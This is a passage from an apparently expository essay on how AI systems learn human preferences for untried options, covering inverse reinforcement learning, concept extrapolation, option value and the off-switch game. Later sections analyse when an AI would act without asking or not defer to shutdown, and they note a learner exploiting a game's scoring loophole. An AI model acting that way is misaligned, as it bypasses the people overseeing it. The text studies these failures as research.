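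People's likes and reposts also agreed with their stated values. Replies agreed much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this may lead the feed to show more posts that people dislike, though they haven't tested whether it is the cause, and they have little data on replies. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but agreed slightly with Republicans'.

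So a learner shouldn't treat all behaviour as equally good evidence of what people want. Following an account or sharing a post is a fairly deliberate choice, and in this study such choices agreed with what people said. An angry reply is a poor reason to show someone more posts like the one that provoked it.

Neither study gives much reason to trust people's answers about options they have never experienced. The Twitter users had just read each tweet when they said whether they wanted more like it. When a person has never tried *x*, they have to answer without experience of it, and the learner can't check the answer against their behaviour.

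### Answers that people make up on the spot

A person asked about *x* may form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. If so, a differently worded question would produce a different opinion, and the learner would be measuring the effect of its wording rather than a preference the person already had.

Economists and psychologists have found that different ways of asking produce different values. The psychologists Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman compared choosing, in which people pick one of two options, with matching, in which they name the amount that would make the two equally good. Suppose *x* saves an hour a week but breaks a plate every month. Someone might turn *x* down, yet say that saving 40 minutes a week would make up for the plate. The second answer implies that they should have accepted *x*.

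The payment method named in the question can matter too. In one pilot survey for the Alaskan study, people offered less if they would pay through taxes than through higher oil prices, although another pilot found no difference.

Carson disputes that such differences show people lack real preferences. Different types of question give people different incentives, so even someone with settled preferences might answer them differently. People have a reason to vote honestly on a yes-or-no question if they believe the government will take the result into account. A robot that asks about *x* and then acts on the answer has a similar advantage, since the person knows the answer will have consequences. But an incentive to be honest doesn't help if the person hasn't formed an opinion. Incentives also don't explain the choice between the hour and the plate, where the person has nothing to gain from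 misleading the robot.

Better descriptions should help people form an opinion about the option they are actually being asked about. The Alaskan interviewers used maps and photographs, and the researchers asked follow-up questions to find out what people thought they were voting for. ReQueST shows people the behaviour itself, so they have less to imagine than if they read a sentence about it. But someone still has to decide what to include. The researchers left out pictures of oiled birds because they expected them to raise the estimate, and a team working for the other side might have left out something else. A robot can describe only what its model contains, so if the model doesn't include noise, a person may agree to a new way of clearing the table that turns out to wake the baby.

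When an option is easy to try and to reverse, letting the person try it is better than describing it to them. They can live with *x* for a week and then say whether to keep it, and the robot can also learn from how they behave during that week. Their opinion may change as the novelty wears off, but it will be based on *x* itself. A trial can't show whether someone would mind losing an heirloom, because the loss can't be reversed. Rehearsing with something less valuable, like the plastic cups, may help the robot learn what falling does, but it won't show how the owner would feel about losing the heirloom.

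Asking again is an easier check. The Alaskan interviewers let people change their vote later in the interview, after they had had time to think. If a person's answers about *x* keep changing, the learner should give each one less weight. If each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the learner needs six more yeses than noes to become 90% confident that *x* is good. But one person's errors on the same question usually won't be independent, because someone who has misunderstood *x* will probably give the same wrong answer every time. Changing the wording, the order or the type of question is a better test, because an opinion that the wording created is less likely to stay the same when the wording changes.

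Even a person with perfectly reliable opinions can judge only the options presented to them. The household's *x* might save an hour a week, but the robot's model also includes an enormous number of other things that nobody does, most of them useless or worse. ReQueST would tend to ask about *x* if its networks already predicted a high reward for it. If nobody has thought of a good option, the robot usually needs some reason to suspect that it is good before asking about it.

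## Inferring high value beyond anything people have chosen

A trend in people's past choices can give a robot reason to suspect that an untried option is good. Suppose a household clears the table in 40 minutes one evening, 30 the next and 20 the one after, and likes each evening better than the last. Nobody has cleared it in 10 minutes, but the robot could reasonably expect the household to like that even more.

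People have never had the chance to choose much of what they would want most. Before surgeons took up ether in the late 1840s, almost all patients were awake during amputations, so they looked for surgeons who worked fast. A learner that stayed within those patients' choices would have kept looking for faster surgeons. But the same choices were good evidence that patients wanted less pain and would therefore have welcomed an anaesthetic. Cautious methods give up such gains because their guarantees extend only to options that the data cover.

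### Following the trend in ranked attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) describes T-REX, a method that learns from attempts ranked from worst to best. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so a robot that maximises it does about as well as its teacher. T-REX fits a reward function that explains the ranking, and this function may give some behaviour that was never demonstrated a higher reward than the best attempt.

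The method trains a neural network to give each moment $s$ of an attempt a reward $\hat r(s)$. It adjusts the network until the totals predict the ranking, using this formula for the probability that attempt $\xi_j$ ranks above attempt $\xi_i$:

$$P(\xi_j \succ \xi_i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\xi_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\xi_i}\hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\xi_j}\hat r(s)}$$

This is the noisily rational chooser again, with two options and $\beta = 1$. A game-playing program then trains to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

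A second method, D-REX, doesn't need anyone to rank the attempts. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate the ranking themselves:

1. Train a program to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Make it act at random some of the time, from almost never to always.
3. Rank the resulting attempts by how random they are, with the least random at the top.
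4. Fit a reward function to this ranking as T-REX does, and practise on it.

The researchers tested both methods on Atari video games, with demonstrations from partly trained programs. For T-REX, they ranked 12 attempts at each game by their true scores, but hid the on-screen score from the learner. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the learner's average score in the best of three training runs.

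| Game | Best demonstration → T-REX | Best demonstration → D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 → 3,336 | 2,216 → 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 → 221 | 59 → 95 |
| Enduro | 84 → 587 | 134 → 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 → 0 | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 → −2 | 14 → −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 → 32,346 | 850 → 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 → 747 | 720 → 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 → 1,033 | 930 → 1,123 |

T-REX also worked with poor rankings. Paid workers who compared videos of the attempts ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the learner still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by score, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

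In Q\*bert, the program found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations contained this trick, so it was a very valuable option that had never been chosen. But the trend explains little of this success, because the reward function that T-REX learned for Q\*bert predicted the scores of better attempts poorly. The reward functions for Pong and Hero had the same problem. In Pong, the learner came to prefer long, close games.

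### When a learner can expect to beat its teacher

Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrations. Let $J^*$ be the best total reward anyone could earn, and $J_D$ the average total the demonstrators earned, both judged by the true reward function. The learner is certain to do better than the demonstrators' average if

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

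Here $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any single situation. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest error of 0.05, the last term is 10, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrators fall short of the best possible behaviour by more than 10, which is more likely when they perform poorly.

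The largest error is taken over every possible situation, including those that no demonstration reached. To use this guarantee, a designer must already know that the learned reward is about right in those situations too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can still beat its teacher without meeting it.

In a kitchen, D-REX would probably learn that breaking plates is bad, even though nobody in the recordings breaks one, because its more random imitations would drop more plates and it ranks those imitations lower. These bad imitations give the learner something worse to compare with the person's behaviour, as the simpler alternatives did for the joystick users. But if a random movement happened to stop the tap dripping, D-REX would also count that as evidence against mended taps, because it occurred in a low-ranked attempt.

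Researchers have since tried to relax the assumptions behind both methods. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method that estimates how skilled demonstrators are without anyone ranking them. It points out that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX both optimise a fixed learned reward, which can go wrong when the agent reaches situations missing from the demonstrations.

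Another approach rewards a learner for exploring as well as for behaving like its demonstrator. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports better scores and more efficient learning than existing methods, but acknowledges that outperforming the demonstrators depends partly on tasks where seeking novelty also earns reward. That is often true of video games, where reaching a new screen usually means progress, but less so of kitchen work, where smashing the crockery would also be novel.

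### Combining several imperfect teachers

A demonstrator may be good at one part of a task and bad at the rest. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use such people without ranking them or modelling their mistakes. The designers state the most that each demonstrator $k$ could be falling short, $\epsilon_k$. The learner then keeps every reward function $r$ that fits all these limits:

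$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's way of behaving and $J_r$ is the average total reward under $r$. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators cover enough of the task between them, every remaining reward function makes the truly best behaviour optimal or nearly so, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour.

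They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the best possible route fell short under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fits one reward function to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

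A test with a small language model gave a similar but weaker result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made errors with the others. The learned model rated a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

No demonstrator on the grid took the best route, but each of its shortcuts appeared in at least one demonstration. The method is therefore good at combining parts that people have demonstrated into an option nobody has chosen, but much less informative about a part that nobody has demonstrated.

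In the example of the 20 choices between *a* and *b*, if both are worth 0 and the designers state that the person falls at most 2 short of the best, the learner concludes that *x* is worth at most 2. It would have reached the same limit after a single choice, because the limit is the number the designers supplied. To supply that number, they needed some idea of how good the best unchosen option could be.

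The remaining reward functions also include useless ones, such as a reward that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline. They also suggest an optional penalty on reward functions that rank an unobserved action highest. With that penalty, the method again treats a never-chosen option as worse by default than what people did.

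### Extending a concept to new situations

Extrapolating trends works best when the new option differs from the old ones only in degree. Other options force a learner to decide what its goal meant. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending them to the new situation. Physicists did this with energy, which meant something slightly different after relativity but was recognisably the same idea. Some concepts can be extended in more than one way. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

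In Armstrong's main example, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always agree, so the pictures give the system no reason to treat them as separate features. Then the system gains the ability to change the writing, so it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer always agree, and to generate several candidates for what its reward might mean now.

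The same problem might arise with *x* in a household. Suppose that in every recording, two people talk while they wash up together. Clean dishes and an hour of company always occur together, so the recordings fit a reward for either. If *x* gets the dishes clean without anyone at the sink, the two rewards give it different values.

The number of candidate features could be huge. Armstrong gives the example of images that show a handwritten digit above an identical one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also identify the image. Unlabelled images can narrow down the candidates. If the system sees many images with different digits at the top and bottom, it learns that those are the features to separate.

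Armstrong strongly believes, but has not proven, that a good model of the world would often place the intended meaning high on the list. A system trained on videos of happy people would fit its data best by valuing the videos, but actual human happiness would still fit far better than stock prices. Armstrong thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or that it must fail, and that finding out will mostly take experiments.

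Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a more ambitious kind of extrapolation. It begins with a person who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. The person asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says the person's "volition" is to get box B. For humanity as a whole, the proposal is to work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A powerful AI would act on these wishes where they converge and support one another.

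This would allow an AI to value options that nobody has chosen or even imagined. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation could be unreliable if the prediction is uncertain, a person's wishes contradict each other, or the result is so far from their present wishes that they would struggle to recognise it. He therefore asks for much stronger agreement before the AI does something people can't understand than before it stops them doing something they would regret.

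Armstrong thinks people have many partial preferences, which they might extend in better or worse ways, rather than one true set of values to discover. Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, depends on people's wishes converging, at least on some matters, once they know and understand more. Neither author has a way to calculate the answer. We also can't check it directly, as we could check for the diamond by opening box B, because we can't ask the people we would become.

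### Tasks that keep their own score

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Go has fixed rules for who wins, so players can test a strange move by playing on from that position as often as they like. Similarly, in mathematics, a proof checker is a program that compares each step of a proof with the rules of logic, and it will accept a valid proof whether or not a mathematician would have thought of it.

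The Atari experiments also had an external test. T-REX learned without the game scores, but the researchers had them, so they know that the trick with Coily was worth thousands of points and that the program trained on Hero earned none. The Hero program might have looked like a success if judged only by its learned reward.

A household has no such score. The closest substitute is people's opinion of *x* after living with it, but *x* can change the people who judge it. A family that has let a robot cook for a year may say they're glad they stopped cooking, partly because they've forgotten what they enjoyed about it.

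Even a fixed score shows only that an option scores well, not that it is what people wanted. Brown and colleagues note that D-REX earned its Q\*bert points through a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. Whether this was brilliant play or exploiting a fault depends on what the game's makers wanted, which the score doesn't show. Success at Go or mathematics is therefore good evidence that machines can find excellent options nobody would choose, but weak evidence that they can recognise such options when human preferences are the only standard.

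### Two reward functions that agree on everything people have done

Let $z$ be the number of hours of housework and childcare that a robot takes over from a parent each week. In all the recordings $z$ is between 0 and 10, and the parent always prefers more help to less. Two possible reward functions are

$$r_1(z) = z, \qquad r_2(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \le 10 \\ 20 - z & \text{if } z > 10 \end{cases}$$

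Under the first, more help is always better. Under the second, help beyond 10 hours starts to replace things the parent would rather do.

| Hours of help ($z$) | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | −80 |

The two functions give every choice between 0 and 10 hours the same probability in the formula for a noisily rational chooser, so observing a million more such choices would not change the learner's relative confidence in the two. Ranked attempts don't help either, because both functions produce the same ranking. But at 100 hours, one function gives a value of 100 and the other gives −80.

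The learner's decision therefore depends on its prior. If it gives each function a probability of one-half, the average reward is 10 for every $z$ above 10, so it has no reason to prefer 10 hours to 100. A learner that maximizes the average reward takes over as many hours as it can if it gives $r_1$ a probability of 51%, but stops at 10 hours if that probability is 49%.

A preference for simple reward functions would favour $r_1$, whose rule is shorter. So would the common assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features, if hours of help is the only relevant feature. But many human preferences reverse once there is too much of something, such as salt in a soup. The simpler rule is a reasonable first guess, though the parent's choices give no evidence for it over the other rule.

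Offering 11 hours would distinguish these two functions, since $r_1$ rises there and $r_2$ falls. If the parent likes it, the learner can discard $r_2$, but not a third function that starts falling at 12 hours.

### Telling values from mistakes

The two functions above at least predict different choices by the parent at 11 hours. A learner that can predict what someone would do in every situation still faces a harder problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) attributes behaviour to the person's reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A learner observes only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

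For any reward function at all, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Take someone who always clears the table in the same way and never does *x*. Three very simple explanations fit perfectly:

- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. *x* is then worse than what they do.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. *x* is then better.
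- The person values everything equally and would behave this way whatever their reward function was. *x* is then neither better nor worse.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. They prove that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the three explanations above are among the simplest that fit. They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of almost the same length, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants a clean table from someone who wants a dirty one and always acts against their own wishes.

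They argue that the explanation people would accept as correct is considerably more complicated, although they don't prove this part. It would have to describe human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This doesn't mean existing learners are likely to get everything backwards. The noisily rational model assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out a person who always picks the lowest reward and one whose behaviour ignores reward altogether. But it still allows a person who gets a reward for whatever they do, so designers also have to limit which reward functions the learner considers, for example to weighted sums of a few features. The learner can't get these assumptions from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative"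 and conclude that some of them have to come from outside the data.

### How wrong the model of the chooser can be

If designers have to assume a model of how people choose, they need to know what happens when it is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the noisily rational model tolerates some errors. With the wrong $\beta$, the learner still ranks possible behaviours correctly. The learner also identifies the best behaviour if people make mistakes in some other way, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best one most often. An excellent *x* that nobody takes violates this condition, because the best action is then the least likely.

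Other errors are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the distance between its inferred reward and the true one can be 0.5 or more, which they consider very large.

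For example, suppose a reward adds 99 points when someone enters the study, takes off 1 for each further step they spend there, and takes off 100 when they leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, these amounts cancel out however long the person stays, so a learner that assumes 0.99 could add this reward to any other without changing the behaviour it predicts. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.98, entering the study and staying there forever is worth 50 points, and the learner may wrongly infer that the person strongly wants to sit in the study.

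An inferred reward can also recommend the wrong behaviour when the model of the chooser is right. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees that an inferred reward will recommend the right behaviour once actions have different effects. One of the main reasons for inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour was to be able to plan again in new surroundings. A new appliance changes what actions do, and is a common way for a household to acquire an option that nobody has chosen.

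These worst-case results show that a learner could be badly wrong, but not how often it will be. They also allow a very wide range of reward functions, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some out in advance could remove the problem, provided the true reward isn't one of those ruled out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite more encouraging work. Experiments by Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model of the chooser can cause large errors, but the errors became smaller as the model improved. Cao and colleagues showed that watching people in several environments rules out some reward functions that would fit their behaviour in a single environment.

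### Narrowing the field

Supporters of extrapolation can accept all these limits and reply that nobody has to rely on behaviour alone. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which designers could try to identify and build in. One such assumption might be that someone who swears after dropping a plate didn't want to drop it. That would rule out, at least for dropped plates, the explanation that people always act against their own wishes.

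Assumptions of this sort are more useful for separating values from mistakes than for predicting where a trend will turn. The learner can't infer from swearing or regret in the first 10 hours of help what the parent would think of 100 hours. To decide between $r_1$ and $r_2$, it could describe a week with 20 hours of help, which $r_1$ values at 20 and $r_2$ at 0, and ask the parent whether that would be better than the present arrangement. It could also ask the couple at the sink whether they would miss washing up together. How much it learns depends on how reliably people can answer questions about things they haven't tried.

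An extrapolation used this way only has to pick out a few options worth asking about from the many that nobody chooses, so it doesn't have to be right. The straight line $r_1$ is poor grounds for taking over 100 hours of a parent's week, but it is a good reason to ask about taking over 12.

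## Weighing a missed benefit against an unforeseen harm

Two learners can hold exactly the same beliefs about a never-chosen option and still treat it differently, because they differ in how much harm they will risk for a benefit. Suppose the usual way of clearing the table is worth 1. The untried *x* is worth 20 if it turns out well and −100 if it turns out badly, and both learners think it will turn out well with probability $p$. On average, taking *x* is worth

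$$20p - 100(1-p) = 120p - 100$$

A learner that maximises the average takes *x* only if $p$ is above about 0.84. A worst-case planner never takes it while −100 remains possible. The pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues gives thresholds in between, such as 0.91 with $\kappa = 100$ and 0.99997 with $\kappa = 10$. At $p = 0.9$, the first learner takes *x* and the others do not. Comparing evidence would not resolve this difference, because they all assign the same probabilities to the same possible outcomes.

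In its published guidance, Anthropic tells its Claude language models to accept a worse average outcome in return for less variance, especially in novel situations, and says "If in doubt, don't". At $p = 0.9$, that presumably means turning *x* down or checking with someone first, although *x* is worth 8 on average and the usual way only 1. Anthropic also warns that overcautious refusals have serious downsides.

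### When a question is worth asking

Now let the learner ask the person about *x*, at a cost of 0.5 for the interruption, and suppose that the answer is always right. If *x* is good, the learner takes it, and if not, it clears the table in the usual way. Asking is then worth

$$20p + 1(1-p) - 0.5 = 19p + 0.5$$

For a learner that maximises the average, asking first beats the familiar option once $p$ is above about 0.03, and beats taking *x* at once until $p$ reaches about 0.995. A reliable answer is so valuable here that the learner should ask even when an option is very probably bad or very probably good.

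People's answers about things they have never tried are less reliable than that. Let the answer be wrong with probability $e$, whether *x* is good or bad, and let $p$ be 0.5. Asking and then following the answer is worth

$$\tfrac12\big[20(1-e) + e\big] + \tfrac12\big[(1-e) - 100e\big] - 0.5 = 10 - 60e$$

This beats the familiar option only if $e$ is below 0.15. Asking and obeying is worth 4 if the answer is right 90% of the time, but −14 if it is right 60% of the time. In the second case, the learner would have done much better not to ask.

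The learner doesn't have to follow the person's answer. After a yes, the probability that *x* is good is $1-e$, so the learner should take *x* only if $e$ is below about 0.16. If $e$ is higher, the learner should stick to the familiar option whatever the person says, so it loses 0.5 by asking a question that can't change its choice.

The size of the possible harm strongly affects how reliable the answer has to be. The next table keeps $p$ at 0.5 and changes only the loss if *x* is bad.

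| Loss if *x* is bad | Average value of taking *x* at once | Highest error rate at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 100 | −40 | 15% |
| 1,000 | −490 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | −4,990 | 0.18% |

A person's casual opinion is good enough when the worst result is a badly stacked dishwasher. When the loss could be 1,000, the person has to be right more than 98% of the time, which is a lot to expect of someone imagining an option for the first time. Asking the person is therefore least reliable when a mistake would do the most harm.

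### Permanent losses and the value of waiting

The example treats the bad outcome as final. Suppose instead that the household can try *x* for a week and then go back to what it did before, so that a failure is worth −5 overall instead of −100. The learner should then prefer trying *x* to the familiar option once $p$ is above 0.24. At $p = 0.5$, trying *x* is worth 7.5. If more than one answer in five is wrong, that is also better than asking.

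When nobody can undo a loss, delay may be valuable in itself. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, is one of two 1974 papers that set out this argument. It considers whether to preserve a piece of wild land or develop it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they keep it this year, they can still log it next year, when they may know more about what it is worth, but they can't reverse the logging if they do it now and later learn that it was a mistake.

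Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods, with all the uncertainty resolved at the start of the second. For the choice between *x* and the familiar option, the value of being able to wait is

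$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x, 1)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[x],\, 1\big)$$

The first term is the average result if the learner chooses after finding out whether *x* is good. The second is the average result if it chooses now, taking the option with the higher average. The difference is never negative. It is 10.5 − 1 = 9.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 18.1 − 8 = 10.1 at $p = 0.9$. It is largest, at about 16, when $p$ is 0.84 and the learner has no preference between the two options.

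In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimated figures for a case where the unknown benefit would come from something nobody had yet used. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of maize in a remote mountain area of Mexico. Breeders might one day use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if the land stayed wild. In a partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits were \$3.1 billion from developing the land and \$0.76 billion from preserving it. A planner who compared only these averages would develop the land at once for any immediate gain. When Fisher and Hanemann allowed for what research on the plant might reveal, they found that the immediate gain would have to exceed \$0.33 billion to justify developing at once.

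That is a fairly modest adjustment. It lowers the estimated benefit of an irreversible action, and the planner then weighs benefits against costs as usual. Arrow and Fisher wrote that such an action may still be the right one.

### Waiting without learning

Delay has this value only if the learner will know more later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This seriously limits the value of delay for a never-chosen option, because watching people for longer may reveal nothing new about *x*. The forest planners could expect biologists to study the trees in the meantime, but a household robot may learn nothing by waiting unless it asks, runs simulations or hears from other households that have tried *x*.

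Sometimes the only way to learn about an action is to take it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this strengthens the case for doing at least some of it. In their example, a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an oil field off the California coast is worth exploiting. They think environmental cases are usually different, because people can study a plant's medical uses without destroying its habitat. They also stress that the argument for going ahead depends heavily on how much development is needed to get the information. The household equivalent of an exploratory well is a short trial, which is possible for a new way of stacking the dishes but not for the loss of an heirloom.

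Waiting also causes losses, which the people affected may not notice. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. If a project starts five years late, nobody gets those five years of benefits back. He also warns that permanent losses can lie on both sides of a decision, as when cutting fossil fuel use increases reliance on nuclear power, which has its own lasting risks. When a value learner leaves *x* alone, that is also a choice, and the household goes without any benefit *x* would have brought.

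Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, balances the two by committing to an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Suppose that the benefit of *x*, like that of the familiar option, builds up evenly over 100 weeks, while the harm arrives in full whenever the learner takes a bad *x*. Each week of waiting then loses 0.19 if *x* is good. At $p = 0.9$, waiting for conclusive information is better than acting now if the information will arrive within 59 weeks. At $p = 0.99$, it is worth waiting only about five weeks.

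If the information never comes, a learner that keeps waiting takes the familiar option for all 100 weeks. By waiting, it loses nothing if *x* was bad and 19 if *x* was good.

### Why an uncertain learner may still not ask

In the example, a learner with doubts about *x* never does worse by asking if the question carries no penalty and the answer is always right, because asking is then worth $19p + 1$, which is at least as much as either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person approve it or switch the robot off. If the person approves exactly the actions that are good for them, a robot that maximises average reward never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

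*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent that is uncertain about our preferences might not defer to us. It may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not learn what we prefer.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free information can't be expected to make an agent's decisions worse, provided that the agent maximises expected reward and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real agents may fail both conditions. Designers might want an agent to give special attention to the worst case instead of maximising expected reward, and such agents sometimes avoid evidence because it could mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so an advanced agent would have reason to doubt that it will always update correctly. Good's theorem also assumes that learning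 doesn't change the person's preferences, but describing an option to someone may make them want it.

This objection applies directly to the cautious methods. In the example, a strict worst-case planner won't ask about *x*, even if the answer is always right, because asking leaves it with 0.5 if *x* is bad, while the familiar option guarantees 1. But this planner also refuses to take *x*, so it misses a possible benefit and never risks the loss of 100. The choice of reference point matters here too. A planner that minimized its largest shortfall from the best available result would ask, because asking falls short by only 0.5 whether *x* is good or bad.

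Faulty updating is a problem for bolder learners as well. Suppose the person's answer is wrong 10% of the time and, independently, the learner draws the opposite conclusion from what it hears 10% of the time. At $p = 0.5$, asking would still be worthwhile with either fault alone, but together they give an error rate of 18%, above the 15% limit.

Neth illustrates the second reason with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 40.5. But she might misspeak, lie or deceive herself, and if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

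Rob would still value hearing her answer if it were then free to act as it chose. But deferring commits Rob to obeying her, and Rob is so confident about the hotel that it would treat a "no" as a mistake.

Other work on the off-switch game finds that uncertainty alone isn't enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a fallible person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

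For a never-chosen option, misleading answers can push the learner in either direction. At $p = 0.5$, they make it ignore a yes and keep to what it knows. A very confident learner behaves like Rob and acts without asking:

| Learner's confidence that *x* is good | Value of taking *x* at once | Value of asking, if answers are always right | Error rate above which it acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
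| 0.90 | 8 | 17.6 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 18.6 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 2.6% |

Neth's second reason is dangerous mainly when a learner is nearly certain about something nobody has ever chosen. Such certainty would have to come from the prior, for example from a strong preference for simple reward functions. Neth makes a related point about the game as a whole, which is that deferring was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right reward function, but if deferring depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and that is presumably just as hard. The stakes can be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows Stuart Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change would also turn the sky orange permanently, and a confident agent might carry out such a plan without asking.

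Designers could require the learner to ask before it takes any never-chosen option that might do permanent harm, even when it calculates that asking is not worthwhile. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong. A learner that is 99% sure about *x* expects to lose about 0.5 by asking first and obeying. If it is overconfident and the true probability is only 0.5, the rule improves its average result by 47, from −40 to 7. The rule is therefore worth having if the designers think there is more than about a 1% chance that the learner is overconfident to that degree. It is useful when the designers doubt the prior and the learner doesn't, because a learner that shared their doubt would lower its own $p$ and ask anyway.

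A rule of asking before taking any option that might do permanent harm works only if the learner can recognize those options and has time to ask. A robot that has never seen anyone break a window shouldn't wait for permission to break one if someone is trapped in a burning kitchen.
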